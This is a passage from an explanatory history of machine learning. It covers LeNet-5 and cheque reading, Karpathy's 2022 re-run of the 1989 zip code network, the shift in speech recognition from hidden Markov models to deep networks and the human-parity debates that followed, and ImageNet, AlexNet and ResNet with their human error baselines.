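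| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the training images | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine, improved version | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin. Tangent distance compares an image with stored examples while ignoring small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness.

LeNet-5 had the same basic design as the 1989 network, but with a larger input and separate layers that made a feature's exact position matter less, as in the neocognitron. Its first layer had 6 feature maps. The next layer averaged each 2 by 2 block of units, halving the number of rows and columns. The third layer had 16 maps that combined the earlier features, and it was followed by another averaging layer, a layer of 120 units, and a layer of 84 units. The output layer compared the 84 values with a stylized picture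 of each digit, hand-drawn on a 7 by 12 grid.

Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on a Silicon Graphics server, about as long as the zip code network had taken nine years earlier. By the same rule of thumb as before, LeNet-5 required nearly 40 times as much arithmetic. The group had used the faster hardware to train a larger network on more data.

### Reading cheques

LeNet-5 was one part of a system that read the amounts on bank cheques. The system first found the amount and cut it into digits. Like Tesseract, it tried many possible cuts. LeNet-5 scored each piece, and the system chose the sequence with the best total score that formed a valid amount.

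Scoring the pieces created a training problem, because many of them were not digits. The right half of a 4 looks like a 1, and it is unclear how to label it. The group therefore labelled only the whole amount. Training then raised the score of the correct reading relative to other possible readings, and the program worked backwards from there to correct the weights. In the commercial system, this stage used a few thousand cheques and adjusted only LeNet-5's last layer and a few other settings. The researchers had designed or trained the other parts separately.

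NCR, a maker of banking equipment, had put an earlier version of the reader in cash machines when it began installing the new system in banks' back offices in June 1996. Léon Bottou, one of the system's designers, estimated in a 2001 workshop talk that it read 20 million cheques a day, about 10% of all cheques in the United States. The 1998 paper gives inconsistent figures for the volume at that time, with several million cheques a day in its abstract and millions a month in its introduction. On either figure, the system was a commercial success. Cheques suited the technology because their vocabulary is small and a bank can pass any doubtful amount to a clerk.

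### Why the network did not take over

The zip code network was not a breakthrough at the time, if a breakthrough is a result after which most researchers on a task change their method. Neural networks in general did spread, and according to LeCun and colleagues, a large proportion of commercial OCR systems used some form of them by 1998. But most researchers had little reason to adopt the convolutional design.

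The convolutional network's lead on digits was small. The best support vector machine matched LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8%, and the uncertainty in these figures was about 0.1 percentage points. Support vector machines were also less specialized, since they didn't have to be designed around the geometry of images. But the convolutional network needed much less computation to run. An ordinary support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, around 40 times the number of connections in LeNet-5, and the improved version needed about twice as many multiplications as the ordinary one. This difference mattered more to a bank processing millions of cheques than to a researcher comparing error rates.

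The design was potentially more useful for larger and more varied images, because their features were harder to design by hand. But training on such images would have required far more computation and labelled data than training on digits. Convolutional networks became the usual method for images only after one won a 2012 contest in identifying objects in photographs.

### Repeating the 1989 experiment in 2022

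In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on computer vision, rebuilt the zip code network to find out how much 33 years of research could improve it. He believed the original digits had been lost, so he drew 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images at random from MNIST and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details, such as which first-layer maps fed which second-layer maps.

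Karpathy's copy made 82 errors on the test set, compared with 102 in the original paper. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days, roughly 3,000 times faster. A powerful graphics processor was slower because the network was tiny and processed one image at a time. Karpathy thought processing many images at once could make training another 100 times faster. A separate web demonstration, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, also uses MNIST and made 84 errors after about 27 seconds of training.

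Karpathy then added later techniques one by one, without making the network any larger:

| Change, added to those above it | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| An error measure designed for choosing between categories | 87 |
| A training method that adjusts the step size for each weight | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, with a simpler curve in each unit | 32 |
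| About 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 24 |

The new error measure eliminated all errors on the training set but slightly increased those on the test set, so the network was fitting its training images too closely. Shifting the images and applying dropout both counteract this. Dropout sets a random share of the units, here a quarter, to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Together the later techniques cut the errors by about 60%. More data also helped without these techniques. The plain 1989 design made 54 errors when Karpathy trained it on 50,000 images.

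These gains would have required long training runs in 1989. The version with 32 errors needed 80 passes through the training set instead of 23, which Karpathy estimated would have taken almost 12 days on the original workstation. The plain network trained on 50,000 images needed 100 passes, or 5 million presentations, which would have taken about three months at the 1989 speed. Karpathy also knew which techniques to try. A researcher in 1989 would have had to discover them, and at 12 days per run, one workstation could complete only about 30 runs a year.

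After these changes Karpathy had run out of easy improvements, and many other modern techniques only help much larger networks. He concluded that further large gains would have required a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make progress. He did not train a bigger network to test this. The 1998 results partly support him, since the error rate on MNIST fell from 1.7% to 0.95% as the LeNet networks grew from 2,600 to 60,000 weights.

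The experiment doesn't measure how many of the original 102 errors modern techniques would remove, because it used MNIST digits, which are easier to read than the zip code digits. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, people can recognize essentially all of MNIST, while a noticeable share of the zip code digits look unreadable. At the 2.5% error rate of the two human readers, a person would misread about 50 of the 2,007 zip code digits. Karpathy's 32 and 24 errors are well below that, and it is doubtful that any technique could do as well on the original test, because many of its images were badly cut or mislabelled. Karpathy also judged each change by its effect on the test set, which makes his final figures somewhat optimistic.

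A more direct test may be possible, because a set of zip code digits from the Bell Labs group is still online, split as in 1989 into 7,291 training and 2,007 test images. Those images have been straightened, a step not described in the 1989 paper, so they may not be exactly the ones used with the original network.

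## Transcribing speech, from statistical models to neural networks

People run their words together when they speak, and they stretch or shorten the same word from one sentence to the next. A speech recognizer therefore has to find where each sound begins and ends while identifying it, a harder version of the problem that touching digits caused for the cheque reader.

In 1971 a study group under the AI researcher Allen Newell recommended that speech recognizers draw on many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to grammar and meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, describes two programs that tried to do this at Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay had a separate module for each kind of knowledge, while Dragon described every level with one simple statistical model. Linguists knew that no human language follows rules that simple, and AI specialists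 doubted that the model could capture the higher levels. But the model only had to be a useful approximation, and it could learn from recordings. By 1991, when Juang and Rabiner published *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, this kind of model was the predominant method.

### Hidden Markov models

A recognizer first cuts the recording into overlapping slices called frames, each about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the previous one, and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers describing its mix of frequencies. A hidden Markov model treats a word as a sequence of states, with at least one state for each sound, and each state produces frames with certain probabilities. The states are called hidden because the recording contains only the frames.

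The words "sigh" and "ice" consist of the same two sounds in opposite order. Suppose that every frame is either a hiss or a hum. The "s" state produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a hum with probability 0.1, and the vowel state does the reverse. After each frame, the model either stays in its state or moves on, with equal probability. The recording is hiss, hiss, hum, hum. Three sequences of states could have produced it if the word was "sigh":

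| States | Probability of the four frames |
|---|---|
| s, s, vowel, vowel | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 |
| s, vowel, vowel, vowel | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073 |
| s, s, s, vowel | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.073 |

These add up to 0.802. Each sequence also requires four choices between staying and moving, so the total is multiplied by 0.5 four times, which gives 0.050. The same calculation for "ice" gives 0.00012, so "sigh" fits the recording about 420 times better. The model can handle changes in speed because it considers different sequences. If the speaker had drawn out the hiss, a sequence with more time in the "s" state would have fitted well.

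Listing every sequence is impossible for longer recordings. With five states that can follow each other in any order, one second of speech, divided into 100 frames, has more than 10<sup>69</sup> possible sequences. But the model's next state depends only on its current one, so the computer can keep one running total per state and update it at each frame. That takes about 5 × 5 × 100, or 2,500, steps.

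Training uses recordings with known text, but nobody has to mark where each sound begins. The computer starts with rough probabilities, estimates which state produced each frame, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Most systems before 2010 modelled each state's frames with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves centred on typical versions of the sound.

The recognizer combines this sound model with a language model, which estimates how probable the words are in that order:

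score of a word sequence = probability of the words × probability of the sounds, given the words

After "a block of", a language model might rate "ice" 1,000 times as probable as "sigh". That would outweigh the factor of 420 in favor of "sigh" from the sounds, so the recognizer would choose "ice".

### Counting word errors

Speech researchers score transcripts by word error rate, as OCR researchers do. Suppose someone says "call me at the bank before noon" and the program prints "call me at bank be for noon". It has dropped "the", replaced "before" with "be", and inserted "for". Three errors in seven spoken words give a word error rate of 43%.

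Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. A program that transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" makes two substitutions and two insertions for two spoken words, a rate of 200%. The measure also gives every word the same weight, so omitting an "um" counts as much as omitting a "not".

### Dictation in the 1980s

IBM's Tangora ran the method on a personal computer with added processors. It had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but users had to pause after each word. They also had to train it on their voices first by reading 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, tested it on seven members of their own research group and measured an average error rate of 5.4%. The language model let it choose correctly among the identical-sounding "to", "too" and "two".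 Tangora often needed the next two words to decide, so the final text appeared about two seconds late.

Each word missing from the recognizer's vocabulary caused more than one error on average. In a test of an earlier version with a 5,000-word vocabulary, about 6.2% of the words were outside that vocabulary. Averbuch and colleagues expected an error rate of about 9%, based on the version's usual accuracy on words in its vocabulary. The actual rate was 10.2%, probably because each wrong guess gave the language model incorrect context for the neighboring words.

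Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for speech without pauses would be possible within ten years. Such systems took longer to arrive, but they cost far less. Dragon Systems spent 15 years developing its dictation program for ordinary desktop computers.

### The government tests

The US defense research agency DARPA funded much of this work, and from 1987 NIST ran shared tests. Whenever error rates fell far enough, the agency's managers moved researchers on to harder material. These are some of the best results from the 1990s:

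| Material | Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous speech, 1,000-word vocabulary, restricted grammar | about 1991 | 4% |
| Radio business news, pilot test | 1995 | 27% |
| Broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Telephone calls, Switchboard-II | 1997 | 35.1% |
| Telephone calls, CallHome | 1997 | 53.7% |

*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the two broadcast news figures, and the speech research group ISIP lists the telephone results. The best news system of 1998 needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of audio, while a faster one needed about ten and had an error rate of 16.1%.

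Switchboard is a collection of calls between strangers who discuss an assigned topic. CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually. Both are hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and mumble. Lippmann (1997) found that even on clear speech read aloud in quiet rooms, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people.

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead, arguing that its accuracy had levelled off in 2001. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats his claims that accuracy had peaked at 80%, that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that Carnegie Mellon researchers had found no change in 2006. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the post poorly informed and objected to judging the field against a film computer.

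If Fortner meant telephone conversation, he was roughly right about the pace. The strongest Gaussian-mixture system in later comparisons still had an error rate of 17 to 19%. But he was wrong about data and computing power. With nearly seven times as much training data, adaptation to each speaker, and several passes over the audio, that system made about 30% fewer errors than a standard one. The field had also lost its main benchmark for telephone speech. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* shows that the tests covered telephone calls until 2004 and then switched to meetings.

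### Deep networks replace the Gaussian mixtures

Researchers had tried neural networks for speech around 1990. A network with only one middle layer took in frames and estimated which hidden state had produced them, and the rest of the recognizer stayed the same. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) write that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data, and that the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures.

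In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto got good results with deeper networks on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences. The group first trained each layer, without labels, to capture patterns in the output of the layer below, then used backpropagation to adjust the whole network. The best deep networks misidentified 20.5 to 20.7% of the individual speech sounds, a modest improvement on the best Gaussian-mixture system's 21.7%. The networks did better on plain frequency measurements than on the more heavily processed features that suited Gaussian mixtures, much as the zip code network had worked without hand-designed stroke detectors.

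A larger gain came when Microsoft researchers tried the approach on Switchboard. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their network had seven middle layers of 2,048 units and about 45 million weights, around 4,600 times as many as the zip code network. Hinton and colleagues list the intermediate results, which separate the causes of the improvement:

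| Sound model | Training audio | Weights | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one middle layer | 309 hours | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 309 hours | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven middle layers | 309 hours | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with better training labels | 309 hours | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
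| The same, with the smallest weights removed | 309 hours | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to speakers, several passes | 2,000 hours | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

A one-layer network given a single frame did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, which fits the disappointing results of the 1990s. Adding neighbouring frames cut the error by 3.7 percentage points, and arranging the same number of weights in seven layers instead of one cut it by another 6.1 points. The layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in deep networks reduced the error by less than one point. With enough labelled data, researchers could get similar results by carefully choosing the size of the random starting weights.

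Switchboard also showed the largest improvement of the five tasks that Hinton and colleagues compared. Word errors fell by 23% on Google's voice input, 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news. On Microsoft's Bing voice search, the share of sentences with any error fell by 16%. The new YouTube system still got 47.6% of words wrong. The smaller gains on YouTube and broadcast news were over stronger older systems, which already adapted to each speaker.

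Graphics processors made the experiments practical by speeding up training 10 to 100 times. The trained network was also slow to run, because it used almost all its weights on every frame. An ordinary processor took 1.6 seconds to handle one second of speech. Storing the weights less precisely and using faster instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

### Human parity and how to measure it

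In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which combined several neural networks. Some were convolutional networks adapted from designs for recognizing photographs, and others had a memory that carried information from one frame of audio to the next. Additional networks, used as language models, rescored the 500 most promising transcripts of each passage.

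The usual figure for human error on Switchboard was 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace it only to a "personal communication". To measure the error rate themselves, they added the test recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a transcription company. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it, and neither knew that these recordings were part of a test.

IBM, which was working on the same test, doubted the result. Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three transcribers with good records and had a fourth check their work, as they report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Before the check, the transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio.

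| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard amounted to about 21 words in a test of about 21,400. The error rate of IBM's system fell within the range of IBM's three transcribers, but Saon and colleagues set the human standard at the best transcriber's rate, 5.1%, and concluded that their system had not reached it. On CallHome, they called parity "a distant dream". Their best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8% there, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's, and leaving out far fewer words may explain most of that gap.

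The Switchboard test also favours machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the standard training data. IBM's best single network had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard but 9.6% to 10.7% on four other sets of telephone calls that researchers had left unused for over a decade.

Both human error rates are reasonable, but they measure different things. Microsoft's shows what a customer would get from an ordinary transcription service, and IBM's is closer to the best that careful listeners can do. In an earlier study of different calls, quick transcription had an error rate of 9.6%, and very careful transcription had one of 4.1 to 4.5%. There is also no perfect transcript to score against. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that the only reference for a spontaneous conversation is another human transcript. The claim of parity on Switchboard was therefore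 fair for routine professional transcription, but the CallHome results don't support a broader claim.

The machine's mistakes mostly resembled those of people, who also confused or dropped short words such as "is" and "was". The one clear exception Xiong and colleagues found was that their system had trouble with hesitations such as "um" and with the "uh-huh" of a listener who wants the speaker to go on.

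### From 2017 to the mid-2020s

Microsoft reached IBM's human standard of 5.1% in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). By 2022 the best published result was 4.3%, as *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports. All these results are on the same Switchboard test from 2000:

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
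| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours of training audio | 23.6% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to speakers | 17.1% |
| Deep network, 309 hours, 2011 | 16.1% |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% |
| IBM, March 2017 | 5.5% |
| Microsoft, August 2017 | 5.1% |
| Best published by 2022 | 4.3% |

Errors fell by 64% in the five years after the first deep network and by 26% in the next six. Some slowing was inevitable because even careful transcribers disagree about roughly one word in 20 on this test.

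Results on Switchboard are weak evidence of how well a system handles a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent. In July 2025, George Saon, who led IBM's 2017 study, told Tech Brew (2025) that every few years someone claims speech recognition is solved, and that IBM disagrees. He named overlapping voices, accents and background noise as the remaining difficulties. IBM's model had recently ranked first on a public leaderboard of speech recognizers.

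### A new part in an old system

Speech recognition, unlike printed OCR, changed its main method within a few years. Gaussian mixtures were still standard in 2012, but in 2016 Xiong and colleagues wrote that neural networks dominated the field. The 2011 Switchboard result is therefore a breakthrough in the sense used here.

The change was quick partly because researchers had to replace only one part of the recognizer. The new network estimated the probabilities of the same hidden states as the Gaussian mixtures, so laboratories could keep their pronunciation dictionaries, language models and search programs. The old recognizer supplied the training labels by marking which state had probably produced each frame of audio. A more accurate old recognizer therefore led to a more accurate network. Shared recordings and a common test also let Microsoft compare its network directly with the best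 older systems. The idea of using a network to estimate the hidden states was by then about two decades old.

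## Naming objects in photographs, 2012

A chair in a photograph can face any direction, be lit in any way and be partly hidden by a table, and chairs differ from one another far more than handwritten 4s do. In the 2000s most computer vision researchers believed that a program could handle such variety only if people designed its features by hand. A leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recount this in a 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), their paper on the network that changed researchers' minds.

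### Visual words and PASCAL VOC

The most popular hand-designed feature, SIFT, describes a small patch of a photograph by its edges. It divides the patch into 16 cells and measures edge strength in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers.

To recognize objects, a program collected patches from the training photographs and sorted similar ones into a few thousand groups, called visual words. One group might contain pieces of wheel rim and another patches of fur. For each new photograph, the program counted how many patches fell into each group and passed the counts to a support vector machine. The simplest version ignored where the patches were, so it could recognize a bicycle anywhere in the picture, but a bicycle cut into pieces and shuffled would have produced nearly the same counts. Later versions kept separate counts for different regions of the picture.

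The main test of such programs was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) contest, which ran every year from 2005 to 2012 and eventually covered 20 categories, from aeroplanes to television sets. In the classification task, a program had to decide whether a photograph contained, for example, a dog. In the detection task, it had to draw a box around each dog. Programs ranked their answers by confidence, and the organizers scored each ranking by its average precision. Suppose two of five photographs show dogs, and a program ranks those two first and third. The share of correct answers is 1/1 down to the first dog photograph and 2/3 down to the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 83%.

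Detection scores rose quickly and then levelled off. A University of Washington lecture charts the best results over the years as 17%, 23%, 28%, 37%, 41% and 41%. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) described progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining programs and making minor changes to successful ones.

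Classification did not stall in the same way. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by the contest's organizers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, compared four years of entries on the same photographs and found that the best score in every category was higher in 2012 than in 2009. Better methods were probably not the only cause, because the number of training photographs had grown by almost two-thirds.

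### Building ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought vision programs needed far more examples. She had already built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and when she moved to Princeton in 2007 she set out to build one covering every kind of object people commonly see. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

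Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and kept the nouns for things that can be counted. Her team searched the web for pictures of each one, and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian for variety. People then had to check whether each picture showed the object. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years.

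Some categories needed more checking than others, since more people can recognize a cat than a Burmese cat. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from each category, and how much they agreed determined how many votes each image in the rest of that category needed. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

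In 2010, Li's team started an annual contest with 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. From 2012, the contest's categories included 120 breeds of dog.

Each image had only one label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry could be marked wrong because the label was "strawberry". The organizers therefore allowed five answers per image and counted an error only if none of them matched the label. The top-5 error rate is the share of images that counted as errors. Random guessing gives a rate of 99.5%, and one entry in 2014 scored the same. In the early contests the organizers also scored the first answer alone, and this ranked the entries in the same order.

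### AlexNet

Programs that used hand-designed features and support vector machines won the first two contests. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet.

The network has eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional and work like those in LeCun's zip code network. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 detectors, each 11 pixels square, at every fourth pixel, and the next four layers combine the detected features into larger ones. After three of the five convolutional layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of a feature map, which makes exact positions matter less. The last three layers are fully connected. The first two of these have 4,096 units each, and the final layer has 1,000, one for each category.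 When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, the error rate for the network's first answer rose by about two percentage points.

AlexNet's units used a simpler function that made training faster. Units in earlier networks passed their totals through a curve that levels off at both ends. Where the curve is nearly flat, a change in a unit's total hardly affects its output. Backpropagation multiplies the curve's slopes together from layer to layer, so a slope of 0.1 in each of seven layers shrinks the correction to the first layer's weights by a factor of ten million. AlexNet's units instead output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is 1 for every positive total, so it doesn't shrink the correction. With this change, a smaller network needed only a sixth as many training steps to reach a given error rate.

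AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training image, compared with 1.3 in the zip code network, so it could easily have fitted the quirks of its training set. To reduce overfitting, the group applied dropout to half of the units at a time in the first two fully connected layers, which held nearly 90% of the weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The group also cut random 224-by-224-pixel squares from 256-by-256-pixel images and mirrored some of them, which allowed 2,048 overlapping versions of each image.

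Graphics processors were developed for video games and have hundreds of small processing units that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. They suit convolutional networks, which repeat one calculation at thousands of positions, because these calculations can also be done at the same time. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for using its graphics processors for other kinds of work. Hinton's group used it for speech recognition in 2009, and Hinton told a conference of machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards.

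AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each when they came out. Neither had enough memory for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of the units on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

### The contest results

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
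| 2011 | Winner, Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, University of Tokyo | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, AlexNet | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner, Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner, Google's GoogLeNet | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner, Microsoft's ResNet | Convolutional networks | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Winner, SENet | Convolutional networks | 2.25% |

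Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% instead of 16.4% because the team submitted several versions. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two more networks that it had first trained on all of ImageNet, which then had about 15 million images. The 16.4% figure is fairer because that version, like the other entries in the table, used only the contest's training images. At 16.4%, AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers. Even the single network would have won by eight percentage points.

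The organizers changed some of the categories in 2011 and 2012, so small differences between those years mean little. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their network on the 2010 images, where its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published result.

### AlexNet and the zip code network

| | Zip code network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of weights | 4 | 8 | 2 |
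| Input values per image | 256 | 150,528 | 590 |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weights | 9,760 | about 60 million | 6,000 |
| Connections | 64,660 | about 720 million | 11,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Passes through the training set | 23 | about 90 | 4 |
| Training operations | 65 billion | about 470 quadrillion | 7 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5–6 days | 2 |

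The AlexNet column is for a single network. As before, the operation counts are based on six operations per connection per image. AlexNet's convolutional layers have about 4% of its weights but over 90% of its connections, because each weight is used at many positions.

AlexNet had twice as many layers as the 1989 network, but training it took about seven million times as much arithmetic. Training it at the speed of the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly 60,000 years.

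### Earlier winners on graphics processors

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argues that AlexNet gets credit that belongs to earlier networks. His colleague Dan Cireşan had written a fast convolutional network for graphics processors by early 2011. Schmidhuber counts four image contests that this network won before AlexNet's victory, two in 2011 on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs, and two in 2012 on microscope images. On traffic signs, the network misread about 0.5% of the test images, while people misread about 1.2%. Microsoft researchers had run a convolutional network on a graphics processor as early as 2006.

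Schmidhuber is right about the dates, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and acknowledge a similarity between the two designs. But the earlier contests covered narrow tasks. The traffic sign contest had 43 categories, and designers make road signs easy to tell apart. ImageNet had 1,000 categories of everyday photographs. Several leading vision groups had already tried their best hand-designed features on it, so they could not dismiss the result as a success on somebody else's problem. ImageNet also had enough labelled images to train a network of AlexNet's size, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call it "the essential missing ingredient".

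### How quickly the field switched

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Girshick and colleagues report that participants at the workshop debated vigorously whether the network's success would carry over to detecting objects in the PASCAL photographs.

Girshick's group settled the question within about a year by showing that features learned from ImageNet were also useful for detecting objects in PASCAL's photographs. Its program picked out around 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, stretched or squeezed each to a fixed size, and ran them through a network much like AlexNet. Support vector machines then used the network's features to classify each region. PASCAL had too few images to train such a large network, so the group trained it on ImageNet first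 and then adjusted it on PASCAL, which raised the score by 8 points. On the 2010 detection test, the program scored 53.7%. An older program that picked regions the same way, but described them with visual words, had scored 35.1%.

*Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) shows that classification scores on the 2007 PASCAL photographs also rose. A method based on visual words scored 54.5% in 2008, and a better hand-designed method reached 61.7% in 2010. The first methods based on convolutional networks scored about 73.4% in late 2013, and the best network in the paper reached 82.4% a few months later.

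ImageNet teams switched quickly to convolutional networks after AlexNet. In 2012 every team other than AlexNet's whose method Russakovsky and colleagues describe used hand-designed features. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. By 2014 almost every team used them. A group at Oxford went from an error rate of 27.0% with hand-designed features in 2012 to 7.3% with convolutional networks in 2014. AlexNet was therefore a breakthrough in the sense used here, 23 years after the zip code network. Companies moved even faster than universities. Within months Google paid $44 million for a firm that Hinton and his two students had set up.

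### Residual networks

After 2012 much of the improvement came from adding layers. The Oxford group's 2014 networks had up to 19, but adding more layers eventually made results worse. This was puzzling, because an extra layer could in principle pass its input on unchanged and do no harm. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 34-layer network got 28.5% of first answers wrong, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

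Their solution, the residual network or ResNet, adds shortcuts that carry the input of a small group of layers around the group and add it to the output:

output = input + change calculated by the layers

If the layers' weights are all zero, the change is zero and the input passes through unchanged. The layers only have to learn what to alter. Shortcuts lowered the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0% but barely affected the 18-layer network's. A 152-layer network later trained by He's group had a top-5 error rate of 4.49% on its own. Several residual networks together won the 2015 contest with 3.57%.

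### The human error rate of 5.1%

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the usual figure of 5.1% for humans. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet as the first program to beat the human figure, but ResNet came ten months later, from the same Microsoft group.

The human figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who later repeated the zip code experiment. He practised on several hundred images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. His screen showed 13 example pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. A second person, who had practised less, labelled fewer images and had an error rate of about 12.0%.

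With 1,500 images, chance alone could move Karpathy's error rate by about 1.1 percentage points either way, to between 4.0% and 6.2%. The 4.94% result falls within that range, so it was a tie. ResNet's 3.57% falls below it, so ResNet did beat Karpathy, but two people are far too few to show what practised people can do in general.

People with less practice than Karpathy do much worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial in which five people had error rates of 11 to 26%, with a median of 19%. By that standard, AlexNet had already beaten a typical beginner in 2012, and a program first beat Karpathy three years later.

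The task also favours machines. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from forgetting that a category existed. A program trained on hundreds of examples of every breed is less prone to both errors. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognizing objects in general.

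In 2020, three years after the ImageNet classification contest ended, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared people and programs more carefully. They tested five trained people and accepted every correct label for an image instead of just one. Only that year's newest programs matched the best of the five people.

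## Predicting text, from word counts to large language models

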